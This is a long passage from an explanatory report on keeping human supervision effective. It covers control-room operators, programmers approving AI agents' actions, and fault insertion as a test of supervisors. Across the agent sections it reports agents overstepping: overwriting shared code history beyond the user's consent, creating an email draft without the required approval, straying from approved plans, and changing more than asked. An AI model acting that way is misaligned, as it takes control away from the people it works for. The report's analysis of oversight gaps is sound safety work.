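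For slower faults, the display should help the operator predict what will happen as well as see what is happening. If the resin plant's message about the feed cut and the cooling valve also includes "valve fully open in about 40 minutes", the operator gets all three of Endsley's levels in one line. It also shows them how long they have, so they can decide whether to finish what they are doing.

Scheduled manual work can improve monitoring and keep skills in use, but the medical and aviation studies suggest that its benefits depend on how it is designed. In the Polish clinics, doctors still did nearly half of the examinations without AI after it was introduced. If the fall in detection was a loss of skill, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Casner's pilots flew well by hand but struggled without the map. Manual periods for pilots should therefore include navigating without the map,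 and an operator who runs the reactor by hand should predict the temperature before looking at the computer's forecast.

Scheduled work won't give operators practice with failures. Suppose the reactor's controller fails once in five years and five crews share the shifts. Each crew will meet a real failure about once in 25 years, and many operators will retire without seeing one. Two simulated failures a year would give a crew about 50 for every real one. Zhang found that drivers were one second faster at their second takeover, which suggests that even one rehearsal helps. But most of those drivers repeated the takeover soon after the first, so a plant can't assume that the gain lasts for years.

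Practice with one kind of failure did not protect Bahner's participants against another, so the simulator should include a controller that stops, one that stays in the wrong mode, and one that keeps reporting a normal temperature from a broken sensor. Instructors should introduce the failure unannounced during a long, uneventful session, after the trainee has had time to lose track of the process. A trainee who knows the fault will come in the first ten minutes practices fixing it but not noticing it.

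## Reviewing the actions of AI agents

A control-room crew whose controller fails once in five years has to stay ready for a failure it may never see, while a programmer who supervises an AI agent has to make a decision every few minutes. The right decision is nearly always to approve, but one wrong approval can delete a database. Many people now do this work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller.

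### How an agent asks for permission

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in the checkout of an online shop. The agent's language model reads the request and produces an action, such as opening a file or running the shop's tests. An ordinary program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which produces the next action, and so on for perhaps 60 steps. Before an action that could do harm, the program shows it to the user and waits. The user can refuse the action, allow it once, or allow it and similar actions from then on. This is supervision in the loop, because the action doesn't run until the user answers.

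Approval requests usually give the user very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of research and commercial products, found that most requests in real products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine step in installing software. Approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and the agent may have just written that script. The same paper examined 290 incident reports and found that inadequate or missing review by the user had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In most of those cases the user had switched the requests off, and in 31 the request hadn't given the user enough information to judge it.

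The resin operator at least has a temperature curve to look at. Someone judging a command that deletes a folder needs to know what is in the folder, whether a copy exists and who else uses it, and none of that is in the command. Reading the finished code won't always reveal the damage. An agent can send customer records to an outside server while it fixes the checkout and still write correct checkout code.

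Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents from two companies. Agents that didn't interrupt the user often tended to leave permission decisions to an AI model. Users had little indication of when this was happening and few ways to control it. In one test, the Claude chatbot was set to require approval for an action, but it created an email draft without asking.

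### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many routine requests keep granting them but stop paying attention to what they grant. Users accepted 93% of requests at that time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

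These percentages don't prove that anyone had stopped reading the requests, because a careful reader would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless. The steps people took to avoid the requests are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

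Permission requests combine most of the conditions that make people miss faults. Harmful requests are rare, the agent is usually right, and each request arrives while the user is busy with something else. Harmful requests also look much like harmless ones when they are shown as raw commands.

Reading everything may not be worth the time, either. Suppose a programmer gets 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 would do damage. Reading a request properly takes 20 seconds and catches 60% of the harmful ones. Reading them all takes 33 minutes a day, and by the sum used earlier for checking batch records it pays only if

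0.001 × loss × 0.6 > 20 seconds, so loss > 33,000 seconds, or about 9 hours

Recovering from a command that deletes a folder of test results takes a few minutes, while recovering from one that deletes the customer database could take weeks. The programmer can reasonably skim most requests but should read a few carefully, and has to know which ones before reading them.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, about 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But only 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten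 seconds defeats the point of being faster.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers to test whether those who carefully review the code an agent writes are also careful when approving the actions it wants to take. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It probably doesn't mean that knowing about incidents makes people careless, but it doesn't support the idea that awareness campaigns make them more careful.

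### One dangerous command per session

These findings are all self-reported. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured what people do. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

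The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier, an AI model that checks each action before the agent carries it out, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic sells the product, and it published these results as it made the classifier the default for most of its individual subscribers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so none of their own work was at risk. A programmer would probably look harder at a command that could delete their own work, though people also tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already got through 50 requests when they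 saw it may have been clicking through fastest from the start.

The most serious gap is that Anthropic gave no false-block rate for the experiment, so nobody can work out from it how well the classifier tells dangerous commands from safe ones.

Even so, real users would have to be more than six times as good as these testers to match the classifier's rate. Fatigue is also unlikely to explain the testers' result, because they missed five in six dangerous commands before the requests had piled up.

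Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because people chose which mode to use, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the figures cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged mild cases more often in sessions that used the classifier, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if the classifier made no one safer.

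### What a person adds to the classifier

A compromise is to use both, so that a person can catch what the classifier misses. In Anthropic's published figures, the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier let through. Adding the testers to the classifier would therefore have blocked 6 more commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
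|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier let through | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

classifier alone: 937 ÷ 1,053 = 89.0%

classifier and tester: (937 + 6) ÷ 1,053 = 89.6%

Adding a person to every decision would have raised detection by about half a percentage point, while also adding all the interruptions. The gain is small largely because the testers caught so few commands. It is also small because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, which would matter even for a much better reviewer. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5.2% of those it let through (6 of 116). If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

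Like two sensors on one corroded pipe, the two checks tended to miss the same things, and a second check is useful only for what gets past the first. The likeliest cause is that some commands look innocent to anyone who sees only the command. A few figures show how much this matters:

| Check | Dangerous commands stopped, of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Classifier and the testers, as measured | 943 | 89.6% |
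| Classifier and the testers, if their mistakes were independent | 953 | 90.5% |
| Classifier and a reviewer who catches 60%, with mistakes that coincide as much as the testers' did | 964 | 91.5% |
| Classifier and a reviewer who catches 60%, with independent mistakes | 1,007 | 95.6% |

The reviewer in the last two rows is hypothetical and equally good in both. That reviewer stops 60% of the commands that got past the classifier if their mistakes are independent of the classifier's, but less than a quarter if the mistakes overlap. So a company that wants a person to check what the classifier lets through should worry less about how diligent the person is than about whether they can see something the classifier can't.

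The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them and releases the ones that seem harmless. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

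| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass makes the system far less annoying and somewhat less safe. It improves discrimination as well as shifting the criterion, with d′ rising from about 2.9 to 3.6, though both figures are rough because they combine two sets of data, one of them small. False blocks are also less of a burden here than in a control room. If 10 actions in 100,000 are harmful, a system with these rates blocks about 400 harmless actions and 8 harmful ones. Nobody has to investigate all 408, because the agent usually responds to a block by trying another way, and the user hears about it only if the agent can't proceed or the blocks mount up.

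In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Users know what they meant, which the classifier has to infer, so this separate evidence could make a human check worthwhile if the question reaches them in a form they can answer.

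### Fewer requests

Many designers hope that people will read requests properly if they get fewer of them. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

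One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For another group, an AI model approved 8 and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 unrequested actions. People who reviewed all 18 blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, and people who reviewed 10 blocked 53.9%. The second group did no better with fewer requests, even though 7 of the 10 should have been refused.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never allow". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so those decisions came back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. This group blocked the least, about 40%. People in all three groups felt equally in control.

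An 18-action day is too short to cause much fatigue, so Yan could not have found a benefit from reducing it. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help, since 30 of the 34 people who saw every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people would review actions well if the software interrupted them less.

### Plans and single steps

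Another option is to have people review a plan instead of individual actions. Before it starts, a coding agent can write a plan, such as "find why the discount is applied twice, correct the calculation, add a test", and wait for the user to approve it. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests.

There are reasons to think that people review plans better than commands, though not necessarily 13 times as well. A plan comes once, before the agent has done anything, so the user reads one page instead of 60 commands. It is written in ordinary language, and the user has to judge whether it matches what they want, which they know better than any machine does.

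But a rejection rate doesn't show whether people were right to reject. If 39% of plans were bad and 3% of commands were, a perfect reviewer would produce exactly these figures. People also reject plans for reasons other than catching mistakes. They change their minds, or see a draft and realise what they forgot to mention, and rejecting a plan is easy because no work is lost. To show that people review plans better than commands, someone would have to plant known faults in both and measure what share people caught in each.

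An agent may not follow its plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers put a good deal of effort into planning with the agent and splitting work into small pieces, but they rarely watched it work. Afterwards, many treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, although some had seen agents stray from the task or forget an earlier decision. One said that correcting an agent midway didn't work, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

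Approving a plan therefore helps settle what the agent should do, but it is a weak way to find out what the agent did. Someone who has approved "correct the discount calculation" has not approved a change to the customer database. Software could hold the agent to the plan by stopping it when it touches files or services that the plan doesn't mention. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey stepped in because an agent had changed more than they asked, and these developers were especially likely to want it to check in when it departed from the plan.

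### When the finished work looks fine

Developers can also let the agent work uninterrupted and review the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied how well this works with 36 programmers, each of whom used an agent to write six short Python functions. Automatic checks ran on each function before the programmer handed it in. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that two of each programmer's functions were correct, two had a defect that made the checks fail, and two had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned the programmers that the checks covered only the basics.

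The programmers found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%). Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether they had caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on the others.

Few of them had simply trusted the agent. Dissanayake and colleagues followed each attempt through the steps of a successful check:

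| Step reached | Attempts, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to what the task required | 40 |
| Produced evidence that would reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect in that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The programmers fixed two more defects in other ways. The most common problem was a check that could not have found the defect. Many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example could not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In five attempts, the programmer produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it, like the Berlin students who opened every reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

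More experienced programmers did better, with advanced ones fixing 57% of the defects and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The programmers seemed to become more alert after seeing the agent fail, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, they caught it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11 (9%). The second figure comes from only six people, and one more catch would have doubled it. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, although the gap survived an adjustment for that. If the effect is real, one success can be enough to undo the added alertness, and occasional failures could not be relied on to keep supervisors alert. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that failures affect people's checking more than good performance does.

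The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed the programmers how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they caught rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed in the second half, though no more frequent. Practice could explain some of this improvement, since there was no comparison group that went without feedback.

### Hand the routine checks to a classifier

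Anthropic has the classifier handle routine actions and leaves the important decisions to people. Since August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have started this way unless the user had chosen another default. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It was more open about the drawback in an earlier account, where it wrote that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

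There is fairly good evidence that people approving a stream of commands catch few of the dangerous ones, and many users have stopped looking at all. Without a classifier, those users would probably have no check, so even one that misses 17% of the agent's oversteps is a large improvement.

The classifier isn't enough by itself, though. Suppose a company's programmers produce 5,000 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, about 4.3 of the 5 dangerous requests would get past people each day, and about 0.55 would get past the classifier unnoticed, or roughly one every two days. The company still needs backups and limits on what the agent can reach.

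There is much less evidence for the second half, keeping people for high-stakes changes. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in the session, and Yan's participants did no better when a model picked out the doubtful cases. Admittedly, neither experiment resembles a proper high-stakes review, in which the software clearly marks the change as serious, the reviewer has several minutes, and a mistake has real consequences. The breast-screening radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a session where cancers were common, so reviewers may catch more problems when fewer of the items are harmless, but no one has yet shown this for agents. A programmer who reviews one change a month may also lose the skill that the review requires.

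### Redesign the agent around the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the number of requests is only part of the problem. Supervising takes judgement, knowledge of the work and a sense of what the agent is doing, and in their view long use of agents weakens all three. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on what users approve, and tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could produce more of these summaries and make poor supervision worse.

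They want developers to treat the supervisor's mental needs as seriously as the agent's abilities, and they propose many measures. Some make people think before they approve an action, for example by having them record their own view before they see the agent's or answer a question such as what would change their mind. Others group related actions so that people can judge them together, or plant known errors in the agent's work to see whether anyone notices. Employers would add breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them do some work without AI, and make sure that whoever approves an action doesn't gain from approving it.

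This is a position paper with no experiment, so its argument relies on studies of the separate measures, mostly in other settings. Those studies are reasonably encouraging. Making people decide before they see advice reduces automation bias, and breaks restore attention. The results from the 36 programmers also fit the argument, because the programmers lacked a well-aimed check, and a good question at the right moment might have prompted one.

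Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for you to judge, while an agent takes actions that you have to authorise. The evidence is mixed. Experience with agents didn't help the 36 programmers, and a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents had become less careful. But Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users more often turned on automatic approval and more often interrupted the agent. These users seem to have changed how they supervise, perhaps sensibly.

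The harder problem is the number of requests. A question that takes 30 seconds to answer is reasonable before a change to the payment system but unworkable before each of 100 commands. People can turn the requests off, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions began with them off. In Buçinca's experiment, people liked the most effective designs least. Planted errors have a similar limit if alertness fades after one good result, because they would have to be very frequent to keep anyone alert. They would still measure how much people miss.

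So the redesign must first reduce the number of requests, and Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks and limits on the agent's freedom in their list. They disagree with Anthropic about how to support the person who reviews the rest. Anthropic asks people to review the important changes themselves but says little about how they will keep the ability to do so. Mitchell and colleagues are right that the job must be designed to maintain that ability, though they can't yet show that their combination of measures would work.

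### One way to divide the review

The online shop could take something from each. It would first run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where commands can't reach customers' data. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that this cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%, which would reduce 100 a day to 16. The agent could edit the project's own files without prior approval, because the programmer can see and undo the changes later. A classifier would judge most of the remaining requests.

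The programmer would approve a plan at the start, and the shop would list a few actions that always go to a person, such as deleting customer data or changing live prices. With that list, the programmer wouldn't have to notice that a request is serious.

100 requests × 5 seconds of glancing = about 8 minutes

2 requests × 4 minutes of reading = 8 minutes

The time is the same, but four minutes is long enough to examine a request. The request should show the command's effect instead of the command itself, for example "deletes 14,200 orders from the live database, last backup 26 hours ago". Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve privileged commands and access to sensitive data without close review. Such lists give reviewers something to check, though the finding may only show that careful people like them.

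For deletions, the programmer should also have evidence that neither the agent nor the classifier supplied, such as their own count of the orders that should be deleted. If they expected 40 and the command would delete a different number, they can refuse it without understanding it.

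## Testing whether the supervision works

The online shop now has a classifier, a short list of serious requests and a programmer who reads them, but its managers can't tell how many bad requests still get through. Managers in this position usually have only a procedure that names the programmer, a log of approvals, and the programmer's opinion that the arrangement works.

The procedure shows only that someone has the job, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight. The log shows only that someone clicked, and Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, so they can certainly click without noticing what they approve. Confidence is also a poor guide, since the 36 programmers who reviewed an agent's code felt confident about most of the defects they missed.

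The record of real faults doesn't show whether the supervision works either. The resin plant knows its supervisor reported 15 faulty batches last year, but it learns about the missed ones only if a customer complains. The supervisor may have caught 15 of 16 or 15 of 60. Rechecking a sample of the batches the supervisor passed helps when faults are common. But at this plant the supervisor passed 936 batches, five of them faulty, and a random sample of 100 would include none of the five more than half the time.

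Inserting faults avoids this problem because the plant knows how many it placed in the work and can calculate the share the supervisor caught.

### How to insert a fault

Test designers should start with the faults that would do the most harm, such as a record in which the cooling valve opens a little further every hour while the temperature stays on its curve. Misspelt batch names are easy to insert, but testing with them gives the plant no useful information. Past incidents and near misses are the best source of test faults. The set should include every kind of fault that matters, because people who learn to catch one kind may still miss another.

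The inserted faults should be about as hard to spot as real ones. The plant can copy the record of a faulty batch and change the batch number and date. The set should include faults that the laboratory or a customer found later, since those caught earlier were probably easier to spot.

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so the number of faults inserted for the test affects the result. If 20 of the plant's 1,000 records are faulty and it inserts 20 more, it doubles the fault rate, and the supervisor will probably catch a somewhat larger share than before the test. Inserting fewer faults distorts the work less, but the test takes longer to show how well the supervisor detects faults.

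Inserted test records should arrive in the normal queue, in the normal format and at irregular times. Supervisors should know that the plant inserts these records, but not when. Someone who doesn't work with the supervisors should keep the list of inserted records.

Inserting a false record can do harm in two ways. If the supervisor misses the fault, the record may pass to the next department, so the software has to withdraw it. If the supervisor catches it, they may cut the feed to a healthy reactor, so the software has to reveal the test before their action takes effect. The supervisor should then see the original record, in case it contains a real fault. Anthropic's researchers prevented the first kind of harm by making sure the dangerous command never ran. Where the supervisor has to act within seconds, as with the stuck feed valve, there is no safe moment to reveal the test, so it should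 be run in a simulator.

For each inserted fault, the plant should record whether the supervisor caught it, how long they took, which readings they opened and how far into the shift the fault appeared. It should also record how often the supervisor flags records that have no fault.

### Fake bombs in the X-ray queue

Airports have inserted faults on a large scale for more than 20 years, using a technique called threat image projection. The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors in 1964.

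The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button. If the item was fictitious, the screen shows a message and the screener inspects the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag. A screener who misses a fictitious item also sees a message.

Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, set out how the US aviation regulator would evaluate an early version of threat image projection. The scanner raised explosives alarms and a person judged them, much as an operator judges a controller's alarms. The evaluation would test whether the inserted images kept screeners alert, whether staff could use the system and whether it could measure individual screeners' performance. Cormier and Fobes expected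 insertions at irregular intervals to work much better than those at a fixed rate.

The best evidence on what projection scores mean comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1,199,838 fictitious items that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. In 1,184 covert tests of bags, screeners caught 79% of the items. If a screener's projection score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of catching the real item were nearly 1.5 times as high, which would raise 79% to about 85%.

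Projection scores help to tell good screeners from weak ones, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would catch. They were higher than the covert test results, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% to find 90% of real threats.

The study is weaker evidence that projection makes screeners better, because every screener worked with it, so there was no comparison group. Average scores rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the stored pictures, since the airport replaced as little as 10% of them each year.

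Software that places a bomb at random in an X-ray image sometimes produces an unrealistic result. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. About a third looked unrealistic because the item seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no attacker would have put it. One showed a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of items that the software placed among loose objects in a tray, compared with 8% of those in bags.

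Projected threat items can sit at odd angles or seem to pass through other objects. A screener who looks for these flaws could score well without being able to find a real bomb, but the effect on scores seems to be small. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 83 screeners searched the same images. Items at odd angles were easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through others were not. The researchers estimated that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. They recommend placing more items in moderately cluttered bags. Some should still appear in trays, or screeners may stop searching them.

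Most cabin-baggage systems can't measure false alarms properly, because a screener who stops a bag with no fictitious item in it may have found a real knife or an oversized bottle of water. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that, of the bags with no fictitious item, some cabin screeners stopped none and others stopped up to 19%. These differences matter because two screeners who both catch 85% of fictitious items look equally good, but if one has a false alarm rate of 2% and the other 15%, their d′ values are about 3.1 and 2.1.

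Checked baggage screening is easier to test because the screener never sees the passenger or the bag. The software can show complete pictures of bags that experts have prepared in advance, half of them harmless, so it can count false alarms exactly. The resin plant can do the same by inserting whole records.

When the system reports that a suspicious item was not a projected image, a screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason projection can't replace covert tests. Another is that covert tests also cover the rest of the checkpoint, including bag searches and pat-downs. Covert tests can produce much worse results than projection. According to Police Magazine's *TSA Screeners Fail to Spot Fake Bombs* (2007), undercover agents got fake bombs or bomb parts past staff in 75% of 70 tests at Los Angeles airport and about 60% of 75 tests at Chicago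 O'Hare.

### Would planted faults destroy trust?

Bainbridge considered a similar method. People often suggested giving monitors more signals to keep them alert, but she thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it. She described a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the aid added to their work.

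Supervisors can still judge the controller accurately when some faults are inserted as tests, if the screen identifies each inserted fault right after they respond and counts real faults separately. A supervisor who found 15 real faults and 18 inserted ones in a year knows that the controller let through at least 15 real faults.

Whether people keep the two apart is uncertain, and the airport research can't settle it. The cabin X-ray machines that Buser and colleagues studied had no automatic detection of explosives, so screeners had no automated judgements to distrust, whereas Bainbridge's worry concerns machines that make such judgements.

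A plant can check whether inserted faults make supervisors distrust the controller by recording the false alarm rate and the time spent on sound records for a few months before it starts inserting them. If distrust grows, both figures should rise. A rise in false alarms from 5% to 8% with no gain in hits would be a good reason to insert fewer faults. A modest loss of trust may be welcome, though, where supervisors had been approving everything.

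Supervisors may also stop trusting their managers. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their projection scores, which gives them a reason to learn what the fake items look like. It is probably better to use the first rounds of results only to improve the job.

### How many faults are enough

A hit rate from a test is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends mainly on how many faults the test contained. For large samples, a 95% interval is

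rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of faults)

Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The formula gives a margin of 2.1 percentage points, for an interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%, which rules out a catch rate as high as one in five for such testers.

Most organisations will have far fewer faults to work with. These are the intervals for a supervisor who catches three-quarters of them, using an exact method that also works for small samples:

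| Faults caught | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 51% to 91% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 65% to 83% |
| 750 of 1,000 | 75% | 72% to 78% |

Twenty faults may be too few to distinguish a supervisor who misses half of them from one who misses a tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a training course raised the hit rate from 75% to 85%, the plant needs about 250 faults before the course and 250 after.

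The same caution applies to the covert tests. Staff caught 25% of 70 agents at Los Angeles (confidence interval about 16% to 36%) and 40% of 75 at O'Hare (about 30% to 51%). Both results are poor, but the difference between the airports is only just larger than chance would explain.

Often the question is whether the supervisor is good enough. Suppose the plant requires that the supervisor miss fewer than one fault in ten. Someone who misses exactly one in ten would catch 29 in a row with a probability of

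0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

So 29 inserted faults, all caught, show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. With 28 the probability is 0.052, which is slightly too high. Stricter requirements quickly become expensive:

| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed, all caught |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the miss rate the plant wants to rule out. The plant has to fix that number in advance, because if it keeps testing until it sees 29 catches in a row, almost any supervisor will eventually pass.

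A test that allows no misses also fails many good supervisors. One who catches 95% of faults meets the requirement but has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. Allowing one miss raises the number of faults needed to 46, and allowing two raises it to 61. With about 180 faults and up to 11 misses allowed, a supervisor who catches 95% passes about four times in five, while one who catches 90% still passes less than one time in 20.

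Very rare faults happen too infrequently for a test to rely on real ones. A controller that fails once in five years would take 145 years to produce 29 failures. Inserting faults at the real rate saves little time. If one agent request in 1,000 is harmful and a programmer sees 100 a day, inserting 29 harmful requests at that rate takes 290 working days. Inserting one in every 100 takes 29 days, but harmful requests are then about ten times as common as usual, so the programmer will probably catch more of them than in ordinary work.

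One solution is to insert faults permanently, as airports do. The higher fault rate then becomes part of the normal job, so the test measures the job as people actually do it. Supervisors should catch more of the real faults too, provided they can't tell them from inserted ones. A company can also pool the results of 30 programmers to measure the group's performance within a day or two, though it will learn almost nothing about any one of them.

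A larger sample doesn't make up for testing the wrong faults. Catching a stuck valve 29 times is no evidence that a supervisor would notice a faulty sensor that keeps reporting a normal temperature.

### Signs that supervision has become a formality

Between tests, a manager can watch for patterns in the ordinary records. A pattern may have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to look further but doesn't prove that supervision is failing.

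| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor approves nearly everything | Nearly everything is sound | Compare approval of inserted faults with approval of ordinary items |
| Reviews take a few seconds | The supervisor is skilled, or the display makes the answer obvious | Insert faults that only someone who reads the details could find |
| The supervisor never intervenes | The machine hasn't needed it, or an automatic stop acts first | Run a drill in which stopping the machine is the right answer |
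| Detection falls through the shift | Later items are harder, or the work gets busier | Insert equally hard faults at random times and compare the same people early and late |

As with the Claude Code figures, the approval rate is almost useless by itself. Suppose a reviewer approves 97% of ordinary requests. If they also approve 95% of inserted harmful requests, their d′ is about 0.2 and they can barely tell the two kinds apart. If they approve only 20% of the harmful requests, their d′ is about 2.7 and the high approval rate is not a concern.

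To interpret review times, the manager needs to know the shortest time in which a skilled person could read the necessary evidence. If that is 30 seconds and the typical review takes four seconds, the supervisor is probably not reading. But some people look at the readings on another screen before they open the request, so it helps to watch someone work before drawing conclusions. Another clue is whether reviews take longer when a record is unusual, since people usually slow down if they are reading rather than just clicking.

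Whether a run without interventions is a warning sign depends on its length and on how often interventions normally occur. The supervisor in the resin example flagged 64 records in 1,000, counting hits and false alarms. At that rate, 50 records in a row without a flag would happen by chance about one time in 27, so such a run justifies a check. In a plant that normally has one intervention a year, six months without one is not a warning sign. The drill should also test whether the stop works and whether anyone answers the phone.

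A fall in detection over a shift is the hardest sign to interpret, because the workload changes as the shift goes on. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, mentions a checkpoint study in which projection scores fell after only ten minutes when the workload was high. If faults arrive at random times, the manager can compare detection early and late in the shift, separately for busy and quiet periods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, the manager needs about 290 faults in each half of the shift, which usually means pooling data from many supervisors. If the fall is real and appears even in quiet periods, shorter turns are the obvious remedy.

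### After a failed test

A failed test means the work since the last successful one may contain faults that nobody caught. The plant should recheck the riskiest part of that work and temporarily replace the supervisor with another safeguard, such as a laboratory test of every batch or a slower process. It can do this before finding the cause.

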